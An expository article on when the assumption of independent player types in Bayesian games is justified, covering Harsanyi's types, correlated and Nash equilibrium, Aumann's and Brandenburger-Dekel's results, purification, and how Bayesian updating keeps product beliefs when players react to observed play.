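# Independent types in Bayesian game models: when the assumption holds if players react to observed play

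## Types, histories and what independence means

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model in which several players make choices that affect one another and at least one player lacks information about the others. For example, a bidder in an auction may not know what the object is worth to the other bidders, and a firm may not know its competitor's costs. A player's type is whatever the player privately knows about itself. The type distribution assigns a probability to every combination of types, one for each player.

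Most models also assume that the players' types are statistically independent, so that one player's type is no evidence about another's. With five players and ten possible types each, this reduces the number of probabilities a modeller needs from 100,000, one for each combination of types, to 50, ten for each player. Whether the assumption is justified depends on where the types come from and on what exactly "independent" means.

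### Harsanyi's device

The economist John Harsanyi introduced types to avoid an infinite regress of beliefs. Suppose two players do not know each other's payoffs. Player 1's choice depends on what player 1 expects player 2's payoffs to be, on what player 1 thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, and so on. Modeling these beliefs directly requires an endless sequence of probability distributions over other probability distributions.

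Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) replaced the whole sequence with a single probability distribution. In his model, chance draws a list of attributes for each player before play begins. Each player sees only its own list, but all players know the joint distribution of the lists. A player's list determines its type. Uncertainty about the other players thus becomes uncertainty about a lottery with known odds, and game theory already had tools for games with hidden chance moves. In Harsanyi's example of price competition between two firms, chance determines each firm's costs, its financial resources and how much it knows about the other firm, so a type can include beliefs as well as payoffs.

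The device needs one distribution that fits all the players' beliefs. Harsanyi's third paper, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, calls a game "consistent" if such a distribution exists, in which case it is essentially unique, and "inconsistent" otherwise. Later work sometimes drops the requirement. In *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025), each type has its own belief about the other players' types, and a common prior is the special case where all those beliefs are conditional probabilities of one distribution.

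This construction does not require types to be independent. Harsanyi noted in a footnote that the distribution generally does not factor into one distribution per player, so strictly speaking the lottery selects a whole group of players at once. Independence is an additional restriction that defines narrower classes of games. For instance, the lecture notes *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* define a "Bayesian extensive game with observable actions" as one in which nature moves first and picks each player's type independently.

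### What a type can fix

Two shops each set a High or a Low price every week. Shop 1 knows that shop 2 has one of two types, which can be defined in three ways.

The types may differ only in payoffs. For example, one type of shop 2 buys its stock at 2 per unit and the other at 6, so a low price of 7 leaves the first a margin of 5 and the second a margin of 1. The analyst then has to solve the game to find how each type behaves. The types may instead differ only in how they play. Both buy at 2, but one always charges High while the other copies whatever shop 1 charged the week before. Or the types may differ in both respects, with the type that buys at 2 always charging Low and the type that buys at 6 copying shop 1.

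Economists mostly use types that fix payoffs, and let equilibrium determine behaviour. Researchers who build artificial agents often need types that fix behaviour directly, because they have no grounds for assuming that the other players are in equilibrium. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) use a type to specify both a player's preferences and how it chooses actions. In practice, such a type can be any program that reads the record of play and returns action probabilities. They argue that this agrees with Harsanyi's original definition, where types are parameters of both the payoff and the strategy functions. The emphasis still differs, because Harsanyi's player has a strategy to choose once its type is given, whereas their type already contains the strategy. The second justification for independence, below, relies on types that contain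 the strategy.

### Repeated play

Albrecht and colleagues use a model they call a stochastic Bayesian game, which combines Harsanyi's types with an environment that changes as the players act.

- There are n players. Player j has a finite set of actions, and aⱼ stands for one of them.
- The environment is always in some state s. After each round it moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and on everyone's actions.
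- The history H is the record of all states and actions so far.
- Player j has a type θⱼ, which fixes its payoff in each round and its strategy.
- The strategy πⱼ(H, aⱼ, θⱼ) is the probability that player j, having type θⱼ, chooses action aⱼ after history H.
- The type distribution Υ gives the probability Υ(θ₁, …, θₙ) of each combination of types.

In each round, every player knows its own type, looks at the history H, and picks an action at the same time as the others. Then the players collect their payoffs, the state changes, and H grows by one entry. The history is public because all players observe the states and actions, while types stay private.

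A type can react to anything that has happened, because πⱼ depends on H. In the simplest case, the copying shop, π₂(H, Low, copier) equals 1 if shop 1's last price in H was Low and 0 if it was High. Types that learn, keep punishing a past move, or change their behavior after a hundred rounds can be written the same way.

Types may be fixed for the whole game or redrawn from Υ in every round. One would normally expect a player with a single coherent way of behaving to have a fixed type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used redrawn types in earlier experiments that paired people with machines, to allow for people who switch between several simple ways of playing.

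Albrecht and colleagues represent fixed types by a "pure" type distribution, which puts probability 1 on a single combination of types, and call every other distribution "mixed". Types are trivially independent under a pure distribution, because nothing in it varies. To ask whether fixed types are independent in any interesting sense, we have to consider the lottery that assigned them or somebody's uncertainty about its result. For fixed types, then, Υ is most useful as the probabilities of that single draw before play.

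### Independence as a product

Types are independent when the probability of every combination is the product of one probability per player:

Υ(θ₁, …, θₙ) = Υ₁(θ₁) × … × Υₙ(θₙ).

Otherwise they are correlated. Two players with two types each are enough to show the difference. *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics* (2025) uses a common prior in which each player has one of the two types with probability p, so that the four combinations have probabilities p², p(1−p), (1−p)p and (1−p)². With p = 0.7, and with A and B as names for the types, the table is:

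| | Player 3 is A | Player 3 is B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 is A | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Player 2 is B | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Learning that player 2 is an A leaves the odds on player 3 where they were, at 0.49 to 0.21, or 70%. For the opposite case, Albrecht and colleagues give an example with three players in which players 2 and 3 never have the same type:

| | Player 3 is A | Player 3 is B |
|---|---|---|
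| Player 2 is A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Player 2 is B | 0.5 | 0 |

In the lower table, each player is an A half the time, so every cell would hold 0.25 if the types were independent. In a two-by-two table, types are independent exactly when the products of the two diagonals are equal. In the upper table, 0.49 × 0.09 and 0.21 × 0.21 both equal 0.0441, while in the lower table the products are 0 and 0.25. Types can be correlated less strongly than this. A table with 0.4 in the matching cells and 0.1 in the others also makes each player an A half the time, but learning that one player is an A raises the probability that the other is too from 0.5 to 0.8.

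Correlated types have a visible effect on play. In a stochastic Bayesian game, once the history and everybody's types are given, the players randomise separately. Someone who sees only the history must average over the types:

P(a₂, a₃ | H) = Σ P(θ₂, θ₃ | H) × π₂(H, a₂, θ₂) × π₃(H, a₃, θ₃),

where the sum runs over all pairs of types. If P(θ₂, θ₃ | H) is a product, so is the left-hand side, and the two actions are independent given the history. If it is not, the actions may show same-round correlation, meaning dependence that remains even for an observer who has the whole record. Suppose that in the lower table type A always plays action A, type B always plays action B, and chance redraws the types every round. Then players 2 and 3 choose different actions in every single round, and no amount of studying H would show one of them reacting to the other.

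### Three claims that go by one name

"The types are independent" can mean three things, and a modeller may be entitled to one of them without the others.

One meaning is that the other players' types are independent of each other. From player 1's position, with two others at the table, this reads P(θ₂, θ₃ | θ₁) = P(θ₂ | θ₁) × P(θ₃ | θ₁). It takes at least three players for this to have any content, because in a two-player game there is only one other type to think about. (An outside analyst of a two-player game does face two unknown types, and for the analyst the issue is already there.)

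Independence can also mean that a player learns nothing about the others' types from its own type, or P(θ₂, θ₃ | θ₁) = P(θ₂, θ₃). This matters even with two players, and the standard definition of a Bayesian game does not require it. *Playing Bayesian games better with separable quantum states* (2026) defines the game so that a player receives only its own type and has no information about the others' types beyond the known correlation in the prior. That correlation can be large. If the two shops buy from the same wholesaler, a shop that finds its own costs high has good reason to expect that the other shop's costs are high too.

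Neither claim implies the other. In the example where players 2 and 3 never match, player 1 has only one possible type, so it carries no information, but the others' types are completely dependent. If instead player 1's type always equals player 2's and a separate coin decides player 3's, the others' types are independent of each other, but player 1 can infer player 2's type from its own. When both claims hold, the joint distribution of types is the product of the individual distributions. Pairwise independence does not guarantee this. Suppose fair coins decide the types of players 2 and 3, and player 1 is an A exactly when those two match. Then any two players' types are independent, but player 1 knows from its own type whether the other two match.

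In the remaining sense, independence concerns beliefs. A modeller's beliefs about types may form a product distribution, whatever the true distribution is. Harsanyi's players know the true distribution, so their beliefs agree with it. The agent that Albrecht and colleagues study knows neither the others' true types nor Υ, so it assigns its own probabilities to a list of guessed types. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) uses separate symbols for the true parameter of the joint type distribution, a player's posterior about that parameter, and the resulting prediction about types.

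Either the true distribution of types or the modeller's beliefs about them can be a product without the other being one. In the example where players 2 and 3 never match, a modeller who insists on a product assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations and misses the pattern. Conversely, suppose chance draws the types independently, but the modeller does not know whether the probability of an A is 0.9 for everyone or 0.1 for everyone, and gives even odds to each. The modeller should then assign 0.41 to two As, where a product would give 0.25, so the right beliefs are not a product even though the true distribution is.

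All three claims can sit inside a single line of algebra. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, review a class of games due to the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, in which types are independent, the players act in stages and everyone sees the actions. There, player j's belief about the others is

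μⱼ(θ₋ⱼ | θⱼ, H) = ∏ μ(θₖ | H), with one factor for each other player k,

where θ₋ⱼ means the types of everyone except j. The product sign makes the others' types independent of each other in j's eyes. The type θⱼ appears on the left and not on the right, so j's own type makes no difference. And μ is a belief, which in principle could depart from the true distribution. As Konicki and colleagues note, the condition holds even after actions that nobody expected: a surprise may change what a player thinks of each opponent, but it may not lead the player to suspect that the opponents' types are correlated.

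### Two equilibrium concepts and two justifications

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Players may randomise, but each does so separately. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumed that each participant "acts independently, without collaboration or communication".

A correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is a joint distribution over combinations of actions. An imagined mediator draws a combination from the distribution and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if each player then does best to follow the recommendation. *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states that, for two players, a product distribution is stable against deviations if and only if its two factors form a Nash equilibrium.

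Both concepts also apply to games with types. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* shows that the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery correspond to equilibrium points of the original game, where the players lacked information.

Albrecht and colleagues note that independent types are common in the literature they survey. One of the two reasons they record is that game theorists justify the assumption by pointing to Nash equilibrium, in which players choose their actions independently, whereas in correlated equilibrium their choices may be correlated. This justification needs a further argument to link how players choose actions to how their types arise, which is what the assumption is about.

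Their other reason is practical. A type drawn independently of the others can still contain a rule for reacting to them, because the history a player consults before each choice includes everything the others have done. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) makes the same point about actions, noting that agents assumed to choose independently given the history can still respond to each other. The copying shop is an example. It is still unclear how much of the dependence between real players comes from reacting to the public record, and how much has another source, as with the two players who never match.

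## Does Nash equilibrium justify independent types?

One way to test whether Nash equilibrium justifies independent types is to take a game without types, add types that only give players information, and compare equilibrium play under independent and correlated types.

### Types that only carry information

Let G be a one-round game. Before it begins, chance gives each player a type, such as a private weather forecast, that does not affect anyone's payoffs. A strategy now picks an action for each type. Aumann (1974) studied games enlarged in this way in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, and this work led to the concept of correlated equilibrium.

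Suppose the types are independent and the players are in equilibrium in the enlarged game. Let σⱼ(aⱼ) be the overall probability that player j plays aⱼ, averaged over j's types. Player i's type is no evidence about the others' types, and those types are no evidence about each other. Every type of player i therefore expects a given combination of the others' actions with the same probability, the product of the σⱼ(aⱼ). All of player i's types face the same problem, so any action that one of them chooses must be a best reply to these probabilities. The σⱼ then form a Nash equilibrium of G, and the types only randomize each player's action, as private coin tosses would.

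If the types are correlated, two types of the same player can expect different things from the others. Each type still chooses a best reply to what it expects. Write p(a) for the resulting probability of the action combination a, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then for every action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where a₋ᵢ means the actions of everyone except i and the sum runs over all of these. A distribution p that satisfies the inequalities is a correlated equilibrium of G.

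The converse of each link also holds. Independent types produce a given Nash equilibrium if each type is the result of a private coin toss, and types produce a given correlated equilibrium if each is the action that the mediator recommends. Aumann proved the version for independent types in 1974, and *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a retrospective that borrows his title, restates it. He called an event "secret" if one player observes it and it is independent of everything the others know, even if they pool their information. Players who act only on secret events and agree on their probabilities can get exactly the payoffs of G's Nash equilibria.

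Independent types and Nash equilibrium are connected, but the players of the enlarged game are in Nash equilibrium whether or not their types are independent. Even when types are correlated, the players choose separately, each knowing only its own type. The same is true when types affect payoffs. For example, two shops that buy from the same wholesaler have correlated costs and can still be in equilibrium. Assuming Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game therefore does not restrict the type distribution. The restriction comes from also requiring the actions to look independent to someone who cannot see the types.

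### The game of Chicken

An example from *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) shows how much this demand rules out. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always yields and the other always dares. In the third, both randomise. If the other driver yields with probability q, yielding gives an expected payoff of 6q + 2(1−q) = 2 + 4q and daring gives 7q. These are equal at q = 2/3, so each driver yields with probability 2/3 and gets an average payoff of 14/3.

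Now suppose A, B or C is drawn at random with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it was A, and player 2 learns only whether it was C. Player 1 dares on A, player 2 dares on C, and each yields otherwise. (Aumann used this device in 1974 for a larger game that has the payoffs of Chicken in its corners.) Each player's type is what that player learns, and the types are correlated because A and C never happen together.

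Neither player gains by departing from this plan. If player 1 learns that it was not A, then B and C are equally likely, so player 2 is equally likely to yield or to dare. Player 1 then expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from yielding and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from daring. If player 1 learns that it was A, player 2 is certain to yield, so player 1 gets 7 from daring and 6 from yielding. The same calculation holds for player 2.

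| | Mixed Nash equilibrium | Correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Only player 1 yields | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Only player 2 yields | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Both dare | 1/9 | 0 |
| How often each driver yields | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Average payoff per driver | 4⅔ | 5 |

Each driver yields equally often in both columns, so a modeller who recorded the drivers separately could not tell the columns apart. If the modeller then multiplied the frequencies with which the two drivers fail to yield, they would predict a crash in one meeting out of nine even when there are none. Switching between Nash equilibria cannot produce the right-hand column either. The drivers' payoffs add up to 9 in each of the two equilibria without randomisation and to 9⅓ in the mixed one, so a lottery over the three gives them at most 9⅓ on average, less than the 10 they get in the right-hand column.

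### What rationality implies

Aumann's 1987 theorem shows that correlated equilibrium does not need a mediator. He describes the players' situation with a set of states of the world. Each state specifies everything that any player might be uncertain about, including what every player does. Each player's private information narrows the states to a subset, called a cell of that player's information partition. In a Bayesian game, a cell is a type. Each player knows its own action, and all players start from the same prior over states.

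Aumann calls a player rational at a state if its action there maximises its expected payoff given its information. He proves that if every player is rational at every state, the probabilities of the action combinations form a correlated equilibrium. The proof is short. Let sᵢ be player i's action as a function of the state, and let g be any rule that replaces i's actions with others, such as "dare whenever you would have yielded".

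1. Player i knows its own action, so within any one cell sᵢ is constant, and so is the replacement g(sᵢ).
2. Player i is rational, so within each cell the expected payoff from sᵢ is at least as high as the expected payoff from g(sᵢ).
3. Multiplying by the probability of each cell and adding up gives the same inequality for the game as a whole. No replacement rule helps player i on average, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

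Conversely, given a correlated equilibrium, let the states be the action combinations and let each player know only its own action. Playing that action is then rational.

None of these steps requires the prior to be a product, so rationality alone gives no reason to expect independent types. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) identifies three further conditions needed to reach Nash equilibrium. First, each player must believe that the others act independently of each other. Second, no player's beliefs about the others may vary with its private information. Third, any two players must hold the same beliefs about a third. The first two conditions are the two claims about types distinguished earlier, applied to beliefs about actions. With two players, only the second condition restricts beliefs. It fails in Chicken, where a driver who dares is certain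 that the other will yield, while a driver who yields thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare.

The theorem depends heavily on the common prior. If each player has its own prior, rational play leads only to what Aumann calls a subjective correlated equilibrium, which rules out very little. In his example of a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, both players expect to win 3. A modeller who doubts that the players share a prior has even less reason to expect Nash equilibrium.

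### Two graduates of the same school

In Chicken a device coordinated the drivers, but Aumann argues that beliefs can be correlated without any device or collusion. Suppose everyone knows that players 1 and 2 went to the same business school, but player 3 does not know what the school teaches. Player 3 will think it quite likely that the two act alike, but cannot guess what they will do. The graduates may be acting entirely independently. Their actions are correlated in player 3's beliefs because player 3 does not know the curriculum, and the curriculum is a common source of both graduates' types.

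Aumann illustrates this with a three-player game. Players 1 and 2 each have two actions and can match in two ways. Player 3 chooses between a cautious option, which pays everyone 2 if players 1 and 2 match in either way, and two bets, each of which pays player 3 3 units if they match in the one way it covers. If player 3 is sure they will match but considers the two ways equally likely, the expected payoff is 2 from the cautious option and 1.5 from each bet. Player 3 therefore chooses the cautious option and everyone gets 2, while no Nash equilibrium gives any player more than 1. If player 3 knew the curriculum, player 3 would make the winning bet, and the graduates, players 1 and 2, would get nothing.

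Correlated beliefs can also make an action sensible that no independent beliefs would support. In a game from Brandenburger and Dekel, player 1 chooses Up or Down, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses among three options:

- A pays player 3 an amount of 1 if player 1 goes Up.
- C pays 1 if player 1 goes Down.
- B pays 0.7 if the pair is Up and Left or Down and Right.

If player 3 is certain that the other two will produce one of those pairs, and thinks each pair equally likely, then B is worth 0.7 and A and C are worth 0.5 each. Now suppose player 3 thinks the others act independently, with probability x of Up and y of Left. Then B is worth 0.7 × [xy + (1−x)(1−y)]. The bracketed expression is a weighted average of x and 1−x, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two, which is the value of the better of A and C. B is therefore worth at most 70% of the best alternative for any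 x and y. An adviser who assumes independence would never recommend B, even to someone who knows that the other two always match.

### Can independence be derived?

A defender of independence can reply that it sometimes follows from what the players know and need not be assumed. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, prove a result of this kind for three or more players. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities it assigns to what all the others will do. Suppose the players have a common prior, all know the payoffs, and all know that everyone is rational. Suppose also that their conjectures are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Then all the players assign the same probabilities to what any other player will do, and these shared expectations form a Nash equilibrium.

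Independence appears in the middle of the proof. Consider only the states in which a particular list of conjectures is common knowledge, and let Q be the distribution of actions across those states. Player 1's conjecture is the same in all of them, whatever player 1 does, so player 1's action carries no information about the others. With three players,

Q(a₁, a₂, a₃) = Q(a₁) × Q(a₂, a₃).

The same reasoning for player 2 gives

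Q(a₁, a₂, a₃) = Q(a₂) × Q(a₁, a₃).

Summing the second equation over player 1's actions gives Q(a₂, a₃) = Q(a₂) × Q(a₃). Substituting this into the first equation makes Q a product of three factors.

This is a real derivation, but it requires players to know a lot about each other's beliefs. The condition fails in the correlated equilibrium of Chicken, because a driver who yields doesn't know whether the other driver is certain he will yield or gives it even odds. It is also not enough for players to know each other's beliefs about each opponent separately. In a three-player example from Aumann and Brandenburger, it is common knowledge that everyone gives even odds on what each other player will do. But player 1 sometimes has private grounds for thinking that the other two players' actions are correlated in a particular way, and the even odds are not a Nash equilibrium.

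Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how one person could know another's conjecture in practice. A car salesman relies on statistics about how customers bargain, and a buyer who knows those statistics knows what he expects of her. They add that she probably does not know that he knows that she knows, in which case his conjecture is not common knowledge, and they do not want to make too much of the story. With two players, they do not need common knowledge of the conjectures, only that each player knows the other's.

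The derivation also covers less than a type distribution does, because it applies only to states that share one list of conjectures. Suppose two people who want to meet choose between two places by a public coin toss. After the toss, each knows where the other will go, so their conjectures are common knowledge and their actions are trivially independent. But across both results of the toss, their actions are perfectly correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger draw the same contrast between their paper, which is about what players know at one state, and Aumann's 1987 theorem, which is about the distribution of actions over all states. A modeller who needs probabilities for every combination of types is working with a distribution over all states, as in the 1987 theorem. Aumann and Brandenburger call the independence of players' beliefs about the others "dubious as an assumption (though not necessarily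 as a conclusion)".

Another possible source of independence is Harsanyi's purification argument, from *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973). It answers the objection that serious people do not make important decisions by tossing coins. As Aumann summarises it, Harsanyi adds to each player's payoffs a small random disturbance that only that player knows. Each player then has a definite best action, but their choice looks random to those who cannot see the disturbance. The equilibria of the disturbed game correspond to the mixed equilibria of the original.

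A simplified version for Chicken shows how this works. Let daring be worth an extra ε × t to a driver, where ε is small and t is a private number that chance draws uniformly between −1 and 1. If the other driver yields with probability q, it is best to dare when εt exceeds 2 − 3q. When both drivers follow this rule, the probability of yielding works out at

q = (2 + ε)/(3 + 2ε),

which is about 0.656 for ε = 0.1 and approaches 2/3 as ε shrinks. Neither driver ever tosses a coin, but together they reproduce the mixed Nash equilibrium.

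The result depends on the two values of t being independent. If both drivers always had the same t, the rule would make them dare together, and each would get about 0 when yielding would have given 2. Since t is a payoff type, purification assumes independent types to derive Nash equilibrium, so using it to justify independent types would be circular. Recent extensions keep the assumption. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) applies the idea to games with several stages, using disturbances that are independent across players.

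### A player's own choice as evidence

In Aumann's model, players base their beliefs about others on all their information, including their own action. Aumann explains that a player learns about others from whatever led to its own choice. For example, a driver in Chicken who is about to yield expects the other to yield with probability 1/2 because of the message "not A", and the decision to yield adds no further information.

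This answer matters when a player considers deviating. The driver who hears "not A" keeps the same even odds on the other driver and so values daring at 3.5, less than the 4 from yielding. Suppose the driver instead treated daring as evidence about what the other will do. In this equilibrium a driver dares only when the other is certain to yield, so daring would seem to be worth 7. Both drivers would then always want to dare, and this would no longer be an equilibrium.

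Frahm (2018), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, explicitly states the assumption that, given a player's information, its conjecture about the others' strategies is the same for every action it might take. Frahm considers this crucial to deriving correlated equilibrium, and gives an example where it fails. Mary has to book a table at one of two restaurants and cannot tell Joe which. She expects him to call the restaurants to find out, and so to come to whichever one she chooses. Frahm also argues that the assumption contradicts another assumption, that players correctly foresee how the others would respond to each of their actions. This objection holds only if Aumann's states include responses to actions nobody takes. On Aumann's account, the states describe what an outside observer does not know, and the observer does not need those responses.

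Some theorists drop the independence assumption even where neither player can influence the other. Fourny (2018), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, distinguishes causal dependence between choices from statistical dependence, which can hold between simultaneous choices. He regards independence as an axiom that one can replace while still assuming that players maximise their payoffs. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with identical source code. With Aumann's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other gets 0. A program that holds the other's action fixed always does better by defecting. But a program that expects its copy to act as it does will cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives it 2 rather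 than 1.

Treutlein models such reasoning with dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, each player's action maximizes expected payoff, given beliefs about the other players that may depend on that action. If the players' actions are independent, a dependency equilibrium is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the Bayesian game. The choices of players who reason like the two programs depend on the correlation between types, so a modeller who expects such reasoning needs to specify that correlation from the start.

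### What this means for a modeller

Frahm's distinction between strategic and stochastic independence helps locate the gap in the Nash justification. Players are strategically independent if none can change what the others do by changing its own action. They are stochastically independent if their actions are uncorrelated. When Nash wrote that participants act without collaboration or communication, he excluded influence. Players in a correlated equilibrium do not influence each other either, since each takes the others' behaviour as given, but their actions can still be correlated. Independent types require stochastic independence, which does not follow from the absence of influence.

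The appeal to Nash equilibrium does show that a modeller can assume both independent types and equilibrium play without contradiction. In a game where types only carry information, the two assumptions fit together exactly. But this doesn't show whether any actual players have independent types. Two firms can be in equilibrium when their costs depend on the same oil price, and the modeller has to find out about the oil price some other way.

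The justification is weaker still for someone who does not assume equilibrium play. Albrecht and colleagues consider an agent that knows nothing in advance about how the other players behave, and give three reasons why equilibrium concepts are of limited use to it. Equilibrium requires perfect rationality, which is hard to justify for unknown players and which people often lack. It also prescribes behaviour for every player, but the designer controls only one. Finally, a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so reaching one does not guarantee a good payoff. A designer who accepts these reasons cannot use Nash equilibrium to justify assuming independent types, unless learning brings the players to a Nash equilibrium anyway.

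Such a designer does not need to if the agent faces only one other player. The agent in their model has a single fixed type, which cannot be evidence about the other player's type, so its beliefs about types are automatically a product distribution. With two or more other players, the agent is in the same position as player 3 with the two graduates, and whether it should treat the other players' types as independent depends on what it knows about where those types came from.

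## What independent types can reproduce when players react to observed play

The practical justification for assuming independent types is that a type can contain rules for reacting to other players. To test this justification, we need to know which patterns of joint behaviour these rules can produce.

Suppose there are three shops, and shops 2 and 3 each copy the price that shop 1 charged the week before. A separate lottery decided each shop's type, and shops 2 and 3 both happened to be copiers. From the second week on, their prices always match. If shop 1 tosses a coin each week to set its price, someone who compares only shops 2 and 3 finds that each charges Low in half of the weeks, and that both charge Low in half of the weeks too. If their prices were independent, both would charge Low in only a quarter of the weeks.

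Suppose the observer also records shop 1's prices. If shop 1 charged Low last week, shops 2 and 3 each charge Low with probability 1, so learning one of their prices cannot improve the forecast of the other. The prices of shops 2 and 3 are correlated overall but independent given the history.

This observer knows that both shops are copiers. If an observer is instead unsure of the shops' types and starts with a product prior, Bayes' rule will never lead them to conclude that the types are connected, however long the prices match.

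### Why product beliefs stay products

The derivation needs three conditions. Each player's action depends only on its own type, the history and private randomisation. State changes depend on the old state and everyone's actions, but not on types. The observer sees the whole history. For fixed types, the steps are as follows.

1. Before play, P(θ₂, θ₃) = P₂(θ₂) × P₃(θ₃).
2. In the first round, types θ₂ and θ₃ choose the observed actions with probability π₂(H, a₂, θ₂) × π₃(H, a₃, θ₃). The move to the next state adds a factor that does not contain the types.
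3. Each later round adds factors of the same kind, using the history up to that round. Let Lⱼ(H, θⱼ) be the product of player j's factors so far. Then P(θ₂, θ₃, H) = C(H) × [P₂(θ₂) × L₂(H, θ₂)] × [P₃(θ₃) × L₃(H, θ₃)], where C(H) collects the factors for the state changes and for player 1, whose type the observer knows.
4. Dividing by the sum over all pairs of types gives the posterior. C(H) cancels, and the sum splits into one sum per player, so P(θ₂, θ₃ | H) = P₂(θ₂ | H) × P₃(θ₃ | H).

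Player 2's factors can depend on all of player 3's past actions, because those are part of H, but not on player 3's type. The observer already knows H, so a player's reaction to it reveals information only about that player.

For example, suppose each shop is equally likely to be a copier or a drifter. A copier repeats shop 1's last price 90% of the time, while a drifter tosses a coin. If both shops repeat shop 1's last price, the probability that each one is a copier, updated separately, rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.643. Updating the four combinations of types jointly, the probability that both are copiers is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.413, which is 0.643 squared.

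*Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) proves a version of this result for players who have both a private payoff type and a private level of sophistication. Beliefs stay independent across players after every history, but a single player's payoff type and level generally become correlated. An odd move may mean that a player has unusual payoffs or that the player has not thought much, so evidence against one explanation supports the other. A modeller who splits a player's type into several traits should therefore not assume that those traits are independent of each other.

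Bayes' rule does not determine players' beliefs after an action that every type would choose with probability zero. In Lin's model this never happens, because every player thinks opponents may be at the lowest level, where all actions are chosen with equal probability. In other models, the modeller has to add a rule for updating beliefs after such actions, such as the one in Fudenberg and Tirole's class of games.

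The condition on state changes also matters. Lin also studies an old puzzle in which people can see whether others have dirty faces but cannot see their own. Chance decides each face separately, and a public announcement follows if at least one is dirty. With two people and even odds for each face, the announcement leaves three equally likely combinations. An outsider who hears it should give probability 1/3 to both faces being dirty. Each face is dirty with probability 2/3, so independence would give 4/9. The faces are no longer independent because the announcement, although everyone heard it, depended on the combination of faces.

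### Types that change with play

Types can also change during the game without becoming correlated. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, study players whose private types evolve in response to public actions. Their motivating examples include advertisers who bid repeatedly for space on a website and power suppliers with private production costs. Player j's next type x′ has probability Qⱼ(x′ | x, a), which depends on j's current type x and everyone's actions a. Given the current types and the actions, the new types are independent.

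An observer can then update beliefs about each player separately:

Pⱼ(x′ | H, a) = Σₓ Pⱼ(x | H) × πⱼ(H, aⱼ, x) × Qⱼ(x′ | x, a) / Σₓ Pⱼ(x | H) × πⱼ(H, aⱼ, x).

The rule first uses player j's action to update the belief about j's old type, then converts this into a belief about j's new type. If no type would have chosen the action, Vasal and colleagues skip the first step.

For example, suppose each of two shops is well stocked or short of stock, with even odds. A well-stocked shop charges Low with probability 0.8 and a short one with probability 0.2. Both charge Low, so the observer infers that each was well stocked with probability 0.8. Suppose that after a week of low prices at both shops, a well-stocked shop stays well stocked with probability 0.75, and a short shop restocks with probability 0.5. Each shop is then well stocked with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the probability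 that both are is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Each shop's stock depends on both shops' prices, so an observer without the price record would find the stocks correlated. Given the prices, they are independent. But if a strike at a common supplier could empty both shops in the same week and the observer did not know about it, the new types would no longer be independent given the record.

### The exact limit

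Since the posterior is a product, the observer's forecast for the next round is one too:

P(a₂, a₃ | H) = q₂(a₂ | H) × q₃(a₃ | H), where qⱼ(aⱼ | H) = Σ Pⱼ(θⱼ | H) × πⱼ(H, aⱼ, θⱼ).

Independent types therefore cannot produce same-round correlation, but they can generate every pattern of play in which the players' next actions are independent given the history. For any such pattern, let qⱼ(aⱼ | H) be the probability that player j chooses aⱼ after history H. If each player j has a single type that plays according to qⱼ, the type distribution is a product and these types reproduce the pattern exactly.

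The probability of a whole course of play is the product of the probabilities of its rounds, each given the rounds before it. Independent types do not restrict how each round depends on earlier ones, so they can represent imitation, punishment, price wars and conventions that players discover as they go. For instance, two players who want to make different choices can each toss a coin to choose until their choices differ, which takes two rounds on average, and then take turns, using the public record of play to coordinate.

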